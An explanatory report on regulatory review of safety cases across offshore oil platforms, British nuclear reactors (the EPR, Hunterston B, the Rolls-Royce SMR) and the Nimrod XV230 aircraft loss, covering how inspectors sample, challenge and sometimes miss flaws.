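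HSE tried an inspection method aimed at this weakness. A team of specialists read an installation's safety case, verification scheme and verifier's reports, looking for two or three serious accident risks specific to that installation that the duty holder might not be managing well. Inspectors then asked the verifier and the duty holder open-ended questions about those risks. Potter and Holroyd say the method consistently improved understanding and reduced risk, but they give no figures.

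### Confidential reports from workers

The crew are the people most likely to know that a damper has seized. Since 2015 the law has required arrangements for them to report safety concerns in confidence. Before that, confidential reporting was a voluntary scheme. HSE later surveyed the industry about this and other changes that new Regulations made in 2015, and *Post Implementation Review (PIR)* (Burger, 2019) reports the answers. Of the seven safety representatives who answered the relevant questions, four named confidential reporting as a benefit, and four raised it as a disadvantage because it did not go far enough.

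Workers reportedly still felt that they were identified when they raised concerns confidentially. Offshore, a worker who has caused trouble may be marked "not required back", and the contractor then has to send someone else. Inspectors had noticed no particular rise in calls since the law changed, and some wanted the Regulations to hold companies to account for discriminating against people who speak up. One company complained that confidential reports could raise unjustified issues. The survey was small, but fear of losing work would help to explain why the new legal duty did not bring in more reports.

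### From resubmission to the duty holder's own review

Under the 1992 Regulations HSE had to read a great many documents. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) compares how many safety cases a typical production platform would submit over 25 years under the old rules and under those that took effect in April 2006:

| Reason for submission | 1992 rules | 2005 rules |
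|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 0 |
| Start of operation | 1 | 1 |
| Three-yearly update | 6 | 0 |
| Significant change to the installation | 4 | 4 |
| Joint operations with another installation | 3 | 0 |
| Dismantling | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **6** |

A shorter notification replaced the design safety case, and companies had to send it earlier, before they submitted their plan for developing the field. This dealt with design cases reaching HSE too late to affect the design.

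The duty holder must now carry out a "thorough review" of its own safety case at least every five years, in place of the three-yearly update. It re-examines the basic assumptions, accounts for ageing and changes to the installation, compares the installation with newer standards and consults the workforce. It sends the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing. The regulator "does not formally accept thorough reviews nor does it assess them", according to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019). It acknowledges receipt and uses the summary to help decide what to inspect. It can also order an extra review. The guide suggests that companies consider using reviewers who are independent of the people who maintain the case, but does not require this.

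HSE made the change so that inspectors would spend less time reading safety cases and more time on installations, checking that companies did what their safety cases described. It argued that a culture of "paper safety" might otherwise develop at the expense of real safety. KP3 supports that argument, since its inspectors found failings that repeated reading of safety cases had not prevented. HSE reports that it moved significant resources to inspection, though the 2020 review doesn't give the number of inspectors or the findings from the extra visits.

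The reform also has a drawback. Duty holders still submit significant changes to HSE for acceptance, but small changes can add up over the years without any one of them triggering a submission. The duty holder is supposed to notice this in its thorough review, so the people who made the changes may also judge their combined effect.

### Rereading 320 safety cases

In 2015, HSE had to go back to reading safety cases. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Union adopted a directive based largely on the British system. Britain then had to bring every existing safety case into line with the directive by July 2018. Burger's review covers 320 installations that went through this process, of which 221 were production installations and 99 were mobile rigs and other non-production units.

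HSE recovered £2.6m for its assessments, an average of about £8,100 per installation. The companies spent about £43m on the change, so the assessments cost about 6% as much as the work they covered. That is a low cost, but HSE had already reviewed most of these cases, and the new rules altered only parts of them. A first assessment of an unfamiliar installation would presumably cost more.

Even this limited exercise did not go smoothly. Inspectors told Burger that where a company had not marked its changes, they had to read and assess the whole document. Some operators rewrote their whole case, so inspectors had to reassess all of it. Companies complained that some inspectors commented on sections the new rules did not affect, and that different inspectors and specialists wanted different content and levels of detail. Some of the inspectors' own comments support the complaint. One mentioned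 inconsistent assessment, another thought assessment could become a checklist exercise, and a third felt that attention had shifted from major hazards to administrative details.

A new requirement for a corporate policy on preventing major accidents caused particular confusion. Neither companies nor inspectors agreed on what the policy should contain, and the policies ran from four pages to well over 20. HSE put off reconsidering the requirement until the next statutory review, due about 2025.

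Ten of the 14 inspectors who responded thought the new Regulations had improved offshore safety and environmental protection, but only six of the 21 duty holders agreed. Owners of mobile rigs did say that the exercise had removed some complacency. Burger's review records costs and opinions but not physical changes to installations, so the exercise cannot be compared with the first round of assessment, when HSE did record such changes.

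### Deluge systems again

HSE now plans inspections for each duty holder and rates the company's performance on each topic. Astutis, a training firm, summarises HSE's figures for 2024, published in September 2025. Inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor, very poor or unacceptable, and raised 616 non-compliance issues. Maintenance and control of work were the worst areas. Nobody died offshore that year, so a company or regulator that looked only at deaths would have missed these problems.

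In a case from the same year, Repsol's standard for its Fulmar A platform allowed less than 5% of the nozzles in a deluge section to be blocked. Energy Voice reports that HSE served an improvement notice after finding that Repsol had imported gas to the platform for 16 days in February 2024 although three sections failed that standard because of corrosion and marine growth. Repsol shut the platform down for ten days to test, flush and clean the system. Because the standard was a number, HSE could show exactly how the platform fell short of it, which had often been impossible during KP3.

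Other companies besides Repsol have had problems with blocked nozzles. In the summer of 2025 Step Change in Safety, a body that represents companies, workers and regulators, issued an alert to the whole industry, *Offshore Deluge Systems* (2025). Companies had tested the steel deluge pipes on their platforms with raw seawater for decades and were getting inconsistent results, and investigators had found faults all the way from the pump to the nozzles. Step Change in Safety asked companies whether their verifiers were checking for the ways these pipes actually fail, such as internal corrosion and marine growth.

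## How nuclear inspectors review a case before giving permission

An offshore operator needs HSE's acceptance before it can start operating, and then returns to HSE mainly when it wants to make a significant change. A company that runs a nuclear reactor, known as the licensee, has to return to its regulator, ONR, more often. Work stops at a series of points in the reactor's life until ONR gives permission to continue. At each point, ONR can ask whether the safety case still matches what engineers have found in the plant.

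### The licence and its stopping points

The site licence for a British nuclear power station carries 36 standard conditions. These four do the most to give the safety case its force:

| Condition | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|
| 14, safety documentation | Have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, from design to decommissioning |
| 15, periodic review | Review and reassess its safety cases systematically, in practice about every ten years |
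| 22, modification | Control every change to the plant that may affect safety, and grade each one by its importance |
| 30, periodic shutdown | Shut the plant down at set intervals for inspection and maintenance, and get ONR's consent to restart where ONR requires it |

The conditions mostly ask for "adequate arrangements", so each company writes its own procedures and then has to follow them. The procedures can also give ONR a veto. Under EDF's procedures for condition 22, for example, the company needs ONR's agreement before it makes the most significant changes. But the company decides how significant each change is, so a change that it wrongly treats as minor may never reach an inspector.

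A licensee has to return to ONR for permission repeatedly. At Hunterston B, a Scottish power station owned by EDF, ONR gave consent for Reactor 3 to start up on 30 November 2015, and the next compulsory shutdown was due to begin within three years.

ONR can also set a hold point, a stage that the company may not pass until ONR lifts it. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes one at Hartlepool, where the graphite in the reactor cores is losing weight. After inspectors examined the updated safety case for the graphite, ONR let the station run for longer. In the same year, ONR raised Hartlepool to its highest level of regulatory attention because reportable events and other indicators were getting worse, so its permission on the graphite was not a favourable judgement of the station as a whole.

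### Reviews inside the company

Condition 14 covers assessing safety cases as well as producing them, so a licensee has to check its own case before ONR sees it. The check is done by people in the company who did not write the case, and the industry calls it independent nuclear safety assessment. Another condition requires a nuclear safety committee to advise the licensee on important safety matters. These reviewers work for the licensee, much as offshore verifiers work for the operator, but they can see far more of the plant and its records than a visiting inspector can.

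Independent review can change the analysis in a safety case before the regulator assesses it. EDF had a preliminary computer model of how the Hunterston B reactor building would move in an earthquake. According to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), the final version took account of independent peer reviewers' recommendations, and EDF used it in the case that ONR then assessed.

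### The Safety Assessment Principles

Inspectors judge a case against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, a published set of expectations about the design of nuclear plants and the analysis that supports it. Most of the principles set goals, such as a site layout that minimises the effects of faults and accidents. Technical assessment guides explain what an inspector should look for in each specialism.

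The principles also include numerical risk targets in pairs. A new plant's risk should be below the upper figure, the Basic Safety Level. If it is also below the lower figure, the Basic Safety Objective, inspectors don't normally press for further improvements, though the ALARP duty still applies.

ONR has redrafted the principles to remove unnecessary complexity and match newer international standards. It is waiting for a government panel to report on tolerable risk before it consults the public. It has also shortened its guides for inspectors by an average of 36%, with help from AI.

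### Choosing what to read

A modern reactor's safety case contains thousands of documents, and inspectors read only some of them. ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) of the EPR, a French-designed reactor, says it is "seldom possible, or necessary, to assess a safety case in its entirety". Inspectors lack the time to read everything, and a licensee might start to treat a regulator that did so as its proofreader.

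Inspectors write an assessment plan before they begin, and they sample the parts of the safety case where an error is most likely or would matter most. A random sample would give a fair estimate of how many pages contain mistakes, but it could miss the one mistake that makes a reactor dangerous.

ONR's *Step 2 assessment of Internal Hazards* (2024) explains how the inspector chose what to sample when assessing fires, floods and other internal hazards for the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor. At that stage the sample covered only full-power operation and the two most important classes of equipment. The inspector looked at the design's new features, including its compact layout, its factory-built modules and the bearings that protect it from earthquakes, and tested the case mainly against nine of the Safety Assessment Principles.

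The danger at Hunterston B was that cracked graphite might stop the control rods from going into the reactor, so ONR chose specialists in graphite, civil engineering and reactor faults to review the case. They relied on ONR's earlier assessments of a nearly identical reactor where they could, and spent their time on what had changed.

The Rolls-Royce inspector shared the assessment plan with the company. Sharing the plan helps a vendor have the right engineers and documents ready, but also tells it roughly where nobody will look. The "deep thin slice" that Dallas recommends offers some protection, because a vendor that knows the topic still doesn't know which chain of references the inspector will follow.

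### Assessing a design before anyone has a site

A reactor vendor can have its design assessed before anyone applies to build it. The regulators created this process, Generic Design Assessment, in 2007, after the government asked them how to reduce the risk of new nuclear projects (Atherton, *Holtec small modular reactor completes nuclear regulators design assessment*, 2026). ONR examines safety and security, and the environmental regulators examine waste and pollution. The energy department decides which designs enter the process. In September 2026 it directed the regulators to start assessing the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026).

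The current process has three steps, which Rolls-Royce was the first to follow:

1. **Preparation.** The vendor and ONR agree on the scope, the documents, the timetable and the known gaps. For Rolls-Royce this took 12 months, during which ONR held more than 200 meetings and other exchanges with the company and assessed more than 40 submissions.
2. **Fundamentals.** Inspectors look for any basic flaw that could prevent ONR from permitting construction, and check that the vendor's methods are suitable. Rolls-Royce began this step in April 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024.
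3. **Detail.** Inspectors examine the evidence. ONR expected this to take 29 months for Rolls-Royce.

A vendor can stop after the second step. GE Vernova Hitachi did so with its small reactor in December 2025, and Holtec did so with its own in March 2026. Each received a published statement of the regulators' findings, but not acceptance of its design.

Rolls-Royce submits a single case that covers environment, safety, security and safeguards (the accounting for nuclear material). The top tier of documents makes the claims and summarises the arguments, and the detailed evidence is two tiers down. Inspectors who are not satisfied have three ways to respond:

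- A **query** asks for information or an explanation.
- An **observation** identifies a gap and lists actions, and the vendor has to agree a plan for closing it.
- An **issue** concerns something serious enough to prevent acceptance.

By early 2026, ONR's *Regulatory observations and resolution plans* listed 16 observations on the Rolls-Royce design, three of which had closure letters. The numbering has since reached at least 21. One observation, on the scope of the internal hazards case, took 14 months to close, from December 2024 to February 2026 (ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-RRSMR-005*, 2026).

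At the end of the review, ONR may issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation. If serious matters remain but the vendor has a credible plan to resolve them, the regulators can give an interim acceptance. Smaller matters pass to whichever company later applies to build the reactor. ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Internal Hazards for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), for example, is a 245-page report on one specialism in the assessment of a Chinese design. The inspector held more than 50 face-to-face meetings with the vendor, used outside contractors for independent analysis, recommended acceptance and left 23 findings for a future licensee.

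After a design is accepted, a company still needs a site licence and permission to build, and has to show that the design suits the ground, coastline and emergency plans at the chosen site.

ONR recovers the cost of its work from the companies it regulates. Its total budget for 2026/27 is £110.8m, which also covers the existing power stations, the Sellafield site, decommissioning, security and transport. In its *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026), ONR promises to redesign its charges to give companies more certainty about cost, which suggests that a vendor entering an assessment cannot be sure what it will cost. The vendor must also pay its own engineers to write and revise the case, which probably costs more than ONR's charges.

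### A fire in the Rolls-Royce design

In the Rolls-Royce assessment, an inspector traces one claim down to its evidence. The claim is that the design can tolerate all internal hazards, including fire.

Reactors carry duplicate sets of safety equipment, with barriers between them so that one fire cannot destroy them all. In the Rolls-Royce design, the barriers have a gap at the interspace, the company's name for the space around the steel containment vessel. Pipes and cables from the duplicate sets have to cross this space to reach the reactor. Rolls-Royce argued that a fire there would have tolerable effects, because the steel modules and concrete would stay below the temperatures at which they fail. Its evidence was a computer model of how hot the gas under the ceiling would get.

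The 2024 assessment had already listed the interspace among several areas where Rolls-Royce had not yet shown that it could keep hazards apart. The inspector found no fundamental flaw and left the matter for the next step because the layout was still changing. In June 2026 ONR raised a formal observation, *Demonstration of Safe Shutdown Capability following Fire within the Interspace* (2026).

ONR objected first to the shape of the model. Rolls-Royce had represented the interspace as an empty box of the same volume. The real interspace surrounds the containment vessel and contains concrete buttresses and partial floors that stop short of the vessel. Hot gas would probably flow to the gap at the edge of each floor and rise along the side of the vessel, which the model could not show. The software was well tested but unsuitable for such complicated shapes.

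Rolls-Royce had also used the model to answer too narrow a question. It had set temperature limits for the steel modules and concrete, but not for the cables, control equipment and valves. The structure might survive a fire that destroyed the equipment needed to shut the reactor down, and Rolls-Royce had not made clear which equipment had to survive. Its overall risk calculation also assumed that a fire in one zone of the interspace would leave the others unaffected, and ONR found too little evidence for that.

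ONR concluded that Rolls-Royce had yet to demonstrate that the reactor could shut down safely after such a fire. ONR suggested first assuming that everything in the space fails. If the reactor cannot tolerate that, Rolls-Royce has to model the fire in the real layout. It also has to justify the layout itself, so it might change the design as well as improve the calculation.

ONR could find all this by comparing the model with the drawings and asking what the results would prove, without testing anything. Rolls-Royce had three weeks to acknowledge the observation and seven weeks to agree a plan, but the date for resolving it depended on the plan.

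### The EPR's control and safety systems

Reviewers found a more basic problem in the EPR, the reactor design now being built at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. A reactor has control systems that run it in normal conditions and safety systems that take over when something goes wrong. If a control system fails, the safety system that protects against that failure must not fail with it.

In April 2009 HSE, whose nuclear directorate later became ONR, wrote to EDF and Areva, the companies behind the design. The letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), raised a formal issue that could prevent acceptance. The main protection system and its backup were both computer-based, had originally been developed by the same company, and were closely connected. Less important systems could also send commands to more important ones, whereas British practice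 was usually to let information flow only from more important systems to less important ones. The control room had no manual controls or displays of the highest safety class.

HSE also objected to the reliability figures. These are the chances, as claimed, that each system fails when the reactor needs it, compared with those for Sizewell B, an operating British reactor:

| | Main system | Backup | Both |
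|---|---|---|---|
| EPR, as submitted | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Sizewell B | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 (implied) | 1 in 10 million |

The last column is the product of the other two, and multiplying is valid only if the systems fail independently. Suppose that one failure in a hundred of the EPR's main system also disabled the backup, through a shared software fault or a bad signal passing between them. The chance of losing both would then be about

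1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million,

which is a hundred times the claimed figure. The connections between the systems therefore undermined the numbers as well as the engineering principle.

Even the figure for the main system alone was too optimistic, because nuclear standards normally set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a computer-based system. EDF and Areva had tested how much their overall result depended on these figures, and the tests showed that more believable figures would push the estimated risk close to or beyond the Basic Safety Level.

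HSE could compare the British design with the EPR that Areva was building at Olkiluoto in Finland, which had a backup protection system that did not rely on computers. Both the Finnish and American versions also had displays of the highest safety class. The companies would have struggled to argue that such measures were not reasonably practicable in Britain.

The French and Finnish regulators had similar concerns, and in November 2009 the three issued the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, published by the French regulator, ASN. According to the statement, the original design did not comply with the independence principle, and the companies had agreed to change it.

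By November 2011 the companies had lowered the reliability claims for the computer systems and added a backup safety system that did not use computers. The protection system could now send information over the network to less important systems but not receive any from them, and the control room would have manual controls and displays of the highest class. ONR's inspector considered that the companies had dealt with the main concerns, but listed nine matters for them to resolve before safety-related construction could begin. For example, they still had to show that the backup was different enough from the computer systems, and justify the revised reliability figures. ONR gave its final acceptance in December 2012.

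This is one of the clearest successes of British safety case review. The reviewers found the flaw in the design documents years before anyone poured concrete at Hinkley Point, and the companies changed the reactor's design as well as the document. ONR raised the issue again in 2019, when it asked the vendor of the HPR1000 to demonstrate that the reactor's control and safety systems were independent of each other (ONR's *Demonstration of independence between C&I systems* (2019)).

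### Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

At Hunterston B, the problem was cracking in the graphite reactor cores after four decades of operation. Each of the two cores had about 3,000 bricks, with channels through them for the fuel and control rods. Radiation makes the bricks shrink and eventually crack. If enough of them crack and shift, a channel could bend and stop a control rod from going in, especially during an earthquake. The safety case therefore had to show that the rods would still go in during an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years.

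In its safety case for Reactor 3, EDF presented analysis showing that the core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks, and committed to staying below 350 to leave a margin for error. In March 2018 an inspection indicated that the number was above 350, though well below 700. The reactor had already been shut down for the inspection, and it stayed shut down while EDF prepared a new case.

EDF had exceeded its limit because its predictions left out the possibility that one cracked brick could crack its neighbours. ONR had missed this omission when it reviewed and accepted earlier cases on paper that used the same approach. The inspection revealed it because the case committed EDF to a numerical limit that someone could check in the core, and that limit was low enough to leave time to react.

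The new case raised the level of damage covered by the analysis from 700 to 1,331 cracked bricks and dropped the lower limit, asking instead for about six months of operation. It predicted more cracked bricks at the end of those six months than the old case had said the core could tolerate. On its face this looks like moving the goalposts. The detailed figures make EDF's argument more convincing:

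| Type of cracked brick | Predicted after 6 months | Predicted after 12 months | Damage analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crack, open 6–12 mm | 109 | 224 | 831 |
| One crack, open more than 12 mm | 22 | 28 | 200 |
| Two or more cracks | 49 | 68 | 300 |
| **All cracked bricks** | **781** | **943** | **1,331** |

A brick with one crack open by less than 6 mm behaves almost like an intact one, and most of the 781 were of this kind. Only about 180 were of the three kinds that distort the core. The figures in the last column add up to 1,331 without the harmless bricks, so EDF had tested its model with about seven times as much serious damage as it predicted.

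While preparing the newer cases, EDF discovered that an earthquake would rock the building as well as shake it from side to side, and that some of the keys holding the bricks together could be up to 45% weaker than it had thought. Many more keys would be overloaded as a result, and the bricks around them might crack during the earthquake. ONR's graphite specialist wanted a more substantial answer to this than the case first gave. EDF then calculated that an earthquake could add up to 100 bricks with two or more cracks to the 49 already predicted. The total of about 150 was half of the 300 in the analysis.

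The inspector also asked EDF to update its predictions with results from a January 2020 inspection of Reactor 4, which had come too late for the original submission. ONR's advisers, who were independent of EDF, made their own predictions and got similar results. Reactor 4 and the two reactors at Hinkley Point B, a sister station, had meanwhile run for short periods under separate permissions, and the cracking found afterwards was within the models' predictions. These short runs tested the models before ONR decided on the more heavily cracked reactor.

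ONR agreed to the restart in August 2020, 29 months after the shutdown. ONR (2020) limited the permission to about six months of operation, after which EDF would have to inspect the core again and submit another case. A later permission allowed both reactors about six final months of operation before EDF began removing the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Hunterston B cleared for six months of operation*. In April 2026 the station, by then free of fuel, passed to the company that will dismantle it.

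EDF had not shown any margin beyond the 1,331 figure, and the inspector thought it looked like the limit of what the core could tolerate, though the analysis behind it was cautious. This would have mattered a good deal if EDF had asked for several more years. But EDF asked for only six months, and the predicted damage was far below the limit, so ONR could reasonably accept this weakness.

### Data, specialists and time

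ONR depends on its licensees for most of the facts. Its advisers could recalculate EDF's predictions for Hunterston B, but presumably had to rely on EDF's inspections of the core. An independent calculation can reveal a mistake in the modelling, but not a crack that the licensee's inspection missed. The advisers may also overlook the same things as the industry, as ONR evidently did when it accepted predictions that left out one crack causing another.

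There are also too few specialists. ONR reports a skills shortage across the nuclear sector and lists a lack of the right skills among the main risks to its own plans. A shortage could slow its decisions and make them worse. Its budget rose by only £0.1m in 2026/27, less than inflation, while more reactor designs were arriving for assessment. Contractors can help, as they did with the EPR and the HPR1000, but an inspector still has to know enough to set their work and judge the results.

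The most common complaint is about how long the review takes. At the end of Rolls-Royce's second step, ONR expected the whole assessment to take 57 months and finish in December 2026. World Nuclear News' *Rolls-Royce SMR progresses to final step of UK assessment* gave 53 months, ending in August 2026. In July 2026 ONR reported that the third step would continue throughout 2026/27, which runs to the end of March 2027. ONR had raised the fire observation only a month earlier, and in March it had raised another about the case for earthquakes, *E3S case development and substantiation for seismic hazards* (2026).

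The government wants to cut design assessments to two years and finish rewriting its nuclear rules by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, 2026, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*). It is acting on a review by its 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. ONR allowed more than two years for the third step of Rolls-Royce's assessment alone. A single observation took 14 months to close, so a similar one raised in the second year of a two-year assessment could still be open when the assessment ends.

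Some of the delay came from Rolls-Royce, which was still developing its layout during the assessment. Inspectors cannot finish judging a fire analysis until they know where the walls and cables will be. A vendor that arrived with a finished design would get through the assessment faster, but changes would be more expensive, so ONR would have less influence over the design. HSE had faced the same trade-off with the design cases for new oil platforms.

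ONR hopes to save time by using assessments from other countries' regulators, particularly the American one, while still making its own decisions. Experience with Areva's EPR reactor partly supports this approach, since three regulators working together got the design changed. It also shows the risk, because the reactor had different safety systems in different countries. An inspector who relied on the Finnish assessment without checking the drawings would have assumed the British version had a backup that it lacked.

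Pressure for speed could also affect how strict ONR is. In July 2026 the government announced that the energy department would take over administrative sponsorship of ONR from the work and pensions department on 1 August. ONR remains independent in law, and sponsorship does not let ministers decide whether a safety case is adequate. But the change brings the regulator closer to the department responsible for getting reactors built, whereas after Piper Alpha the government moved offshore safety away from the department that promoted oil and gas production.

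The Rolls-Royce schedule has some slack. The first three reactors are due to go to Wylfa in Wales, with a final investment decision in 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026). Work on the site-specific design began in 2026, and in November the construction company Skanska finished a trial version of the pedestals for the earthquake bearings. The trial showed that Skanska can make the pedestals in a factory. Another of ONR's observations concerns how reliably the bearings will protect the reactor in an earthquake, which the trial did not show.

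## How the Nimrod safety case passed its reviews

British nuclear inspectors found the weakness in the EPR's safety systems by reading the documents and asking whether the figures could be right. A few years earlier, three organisations had prepared or checked the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) patrol aircraft. All three let through a plainly unfinished entry on the hazard of fire around a hot air pipe. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in flight, almost certainly from that pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

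### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft on its way to a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after the refuelling. Within a minute the fire had broken through the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned towards Kandahar and sent a distress call. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, the pilot of a Harrier above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

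Enemy forces near the crash site cut short the investigation there, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, but investigators had photographs and some recording equipment from the aircraft. After seven months, an RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably come into contact with a hot air duct in a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay. In December 2007 the defence secretary published the Board's findings and announced a wider review under a senior barrister (WiredGov, 2007). The head of the RAF had advised him that the remaining Nimrods were safe to fly.

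The barrister was Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation specialist, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) nearly two years later. In its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reproduces as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he wrote that there could be no doubt about what ignited the fuel. It was the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air for starting the engines, or the pipework that led from it to a cooling system. He was less certain about where the fuel came from, and ranked the possibilities:

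1. Fuel overflowed during the refuelling.
2. Fuel leaked from a pipe coupling in the bay.
3. The duct failed and its hot air damaged a coupling. He thought this much less likely than the other two.

Britain created the Military Aviation Authority after the accident, and the regulator's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes the indirect route the overflow would have taken. A valve on a tank further forward released surplus fuel, which ran back along the outside of the fuselage and came in again through joints and seals. If that is what happened, no part of the aircraft failed. The valve and the duct worked as designed, and maintenance staff looking for broken parts would have found none. The danger came from how the parts were arranged, and finding such dangers is one of the main reasons for writing a safety case.

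The arrangement had built up over 20 years. The manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added the cooling system in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The duct and the cooling system put very hot pipes into a bay that also held fuel pipes. The hot pipes and fuel pipes were close together at the bottom of the bay, according to a column published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE). The refuelling equipment added another route for fuel to enter the bay.

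### Who wrote the case and who checked it

From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's had begun the year before and ended in 2005. Three organisations took part:

- **BAE Systems**, the successor to the companies that had designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. It had to identify the hazards and assess them.
- **The Nimrod Integrated Project Team**, the group in the Ministry of Defence that supported the fleet, was BAE's customer. It also carried out the third phase, which was to deal with the hazards that BAE had left unresolved.
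- **QinetiQ**, a company formed out of the ministry's own research laboratories, acted as independent adviser to the project team.

No outside regulator had to accept the Nimrod safety case, whereas HSE had to accept those offshore. The ministry ordered the case, wrote part of it, approved it, and hired QinetiQ, the adviser that checked it. Haddon-Cave found that the team had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and that QinetiQ never clarified its own role.

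The case cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance. Shell had spent £1m to £1.5m on the case for a single oil platform a decade earlier, but the two systems are very different, so the comparison doesn't prove that the ministry paid too little. Haddon-Cave criticised how BAE used the time and money, finding that it had planned and managed its two phases badly, rushed the work and cut corners.

### What the case claimed about the bay

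A hazard log lists each hazard that the analysts have identified, with its risk rating and its status, open or closed. In the Nimrod's log, H73 was the entry for a fire caused by the cross-feed duct and the pipework of the cooling system. So the analysts had searched for hazards and had found this one, at least in outline. They had much less success in describing the bay and what happened in it. The Military Aviation Authority goes through the errors, and most of them would have been easy to discover:

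| Claim in the safety case | The real aircraft | How a reviewer could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| A system in the bay would detect and put out a fire | The bay had no such system | Look in the bay or at the drawings |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply the cooling system | Ask a crew |
| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts at all | Look in the bay |
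| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 | Read the maintenance records |

The safety case left out the overflow route entirely. The RAF already knew from experience that the valve could release fuel during refuelling and that fuel running along the fuselage could re-enter the aircraft further aft, but nobody had connected this with the hot duct.

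The false claim about fire protection was probably the most harmful. The crew had no means of putting out a fire in the bay, but an analyst who believed it had a fire-fighting system could think a leak would be survivable and spend the time on another hazard.

The leak rate shows how far an estimate can drift from experience. Suppose the whole fleet flew 20,000 hours a year, a round number for illustration. At one leak in a million hours, the RAF would expect

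20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.02 leaks a year,

or one every 50 years. With 30 a year, the real rate was 1,500 times as high. The estimate may have been for each coupling separately, which would narrow the gap. If each aircraft had 100 couplings, the expected number would be two a year and the real rate 15 times as high. Either way, someone with the maintenance records could have seen that the figure was wrong.

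The crews and engineers who could have corrected these claims had little part in the work. People at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, did not know that the safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE site in Chadderton. After the accident, the RAF's commander-in-chief insisted that any review of the case involve air and ground crews, because they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

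BAE had therefore made some attempt to ask whether its list of hazards was complete, but it had not adequately checked whether its evidence was true or whether the aircraft matched the description.

### The handover

BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" (work on them was unfinished) and 30% "Unclassified" (they had no risk rating). H73 was in both groups, so together they covered less than 70% of the hazards. For many of these hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

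In 2004 BAE presented its results to the project team and QinetiQ at a series of handover meetings. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company gave them the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly and that they could sign it off. He also concluded that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. This was his most serious charge, and he thought it raised questions about the company's ethical culture.

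A reviewer who relies on the author's presentation has little defence against this. But the unresolved hazards were in the reports that BAE delivered, and anyone who opened those reports could have counted them without any knowledge of aircraft. The Nimrod reviewers only had to ask how many hazards were still open and who was going to close each one, which is much easier than looking for hazards that the analysts had missed.

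### The adviser who did not read the reports

QinetiQ did not adequately brief the person it sent to the critical handover meeting. By Haddon-Cave's account, the company asked no intelligent questions at the meetings and did not advise its customer properly. It had also not checked that BAE was judging the risks appropriately and including evidence for the measures meant to control them. It later "signed-off" BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. Haddon-Cave described QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant".

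QinetiQ would have satisfied a rule requiring an independent reviewer. It was a separate company from BAE, it had not written the case, and it worked for the customer. But it did not read the reports, so it could not tell whether the case was complete, whether the conclusion followed, or whether the claims matched the maintenance records and the aircraft.

QinetiQ's approval may have been worse than no review at all, because it let the project team believe that technically qualified outsiders had found nothing wrong. If team members had known that nobody had checked the safety case, they would have had a reason to read it carefully.

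At the Hunterston B nuclear station, the independent reviewers' recommendations changed the earthquake model, so their work had a visible result. The Nimrod team could have asked QinetiQ for a visible result too, such as a list of the claims it had tested and what it had found, which an adviser could not have produced without opening the reports.

### How the ministry closed H73

The project team now had to decide what to do about the hazards that BAE had left unresolved, a step that military engineers call sentencing. The team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the whole task without enough supervision. It did not read BAE's reports carefully or follow its own safety management plan.

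It rated H73 "Tolerable". Military risk ratings combine an accident's severity with its likelihood. A fire that could destroy the aircraft was bound to have the highest severity, so only a very low likelihood could make the risk tolerable. Army Technology reports that the assessment had graded an explosion as "improbable", and that George Baber, who had led the team, accepted at the coroner's inquest in Oxford that the grade should have been higher. He called having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe a "fundamental design flaw".

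So the rating of H73 depended on a judgement about frequency, as the ALARP calculation for an oil platform does. The safety case described fuel leaks as improbable, and its claims about insulation, fire protection and limited use of the duct made a disaster appear even less likely. A reviewer could have traced "improbable" back to its evidence and, within one or two steps, found a leak rate that the RAF's own records contradicted.

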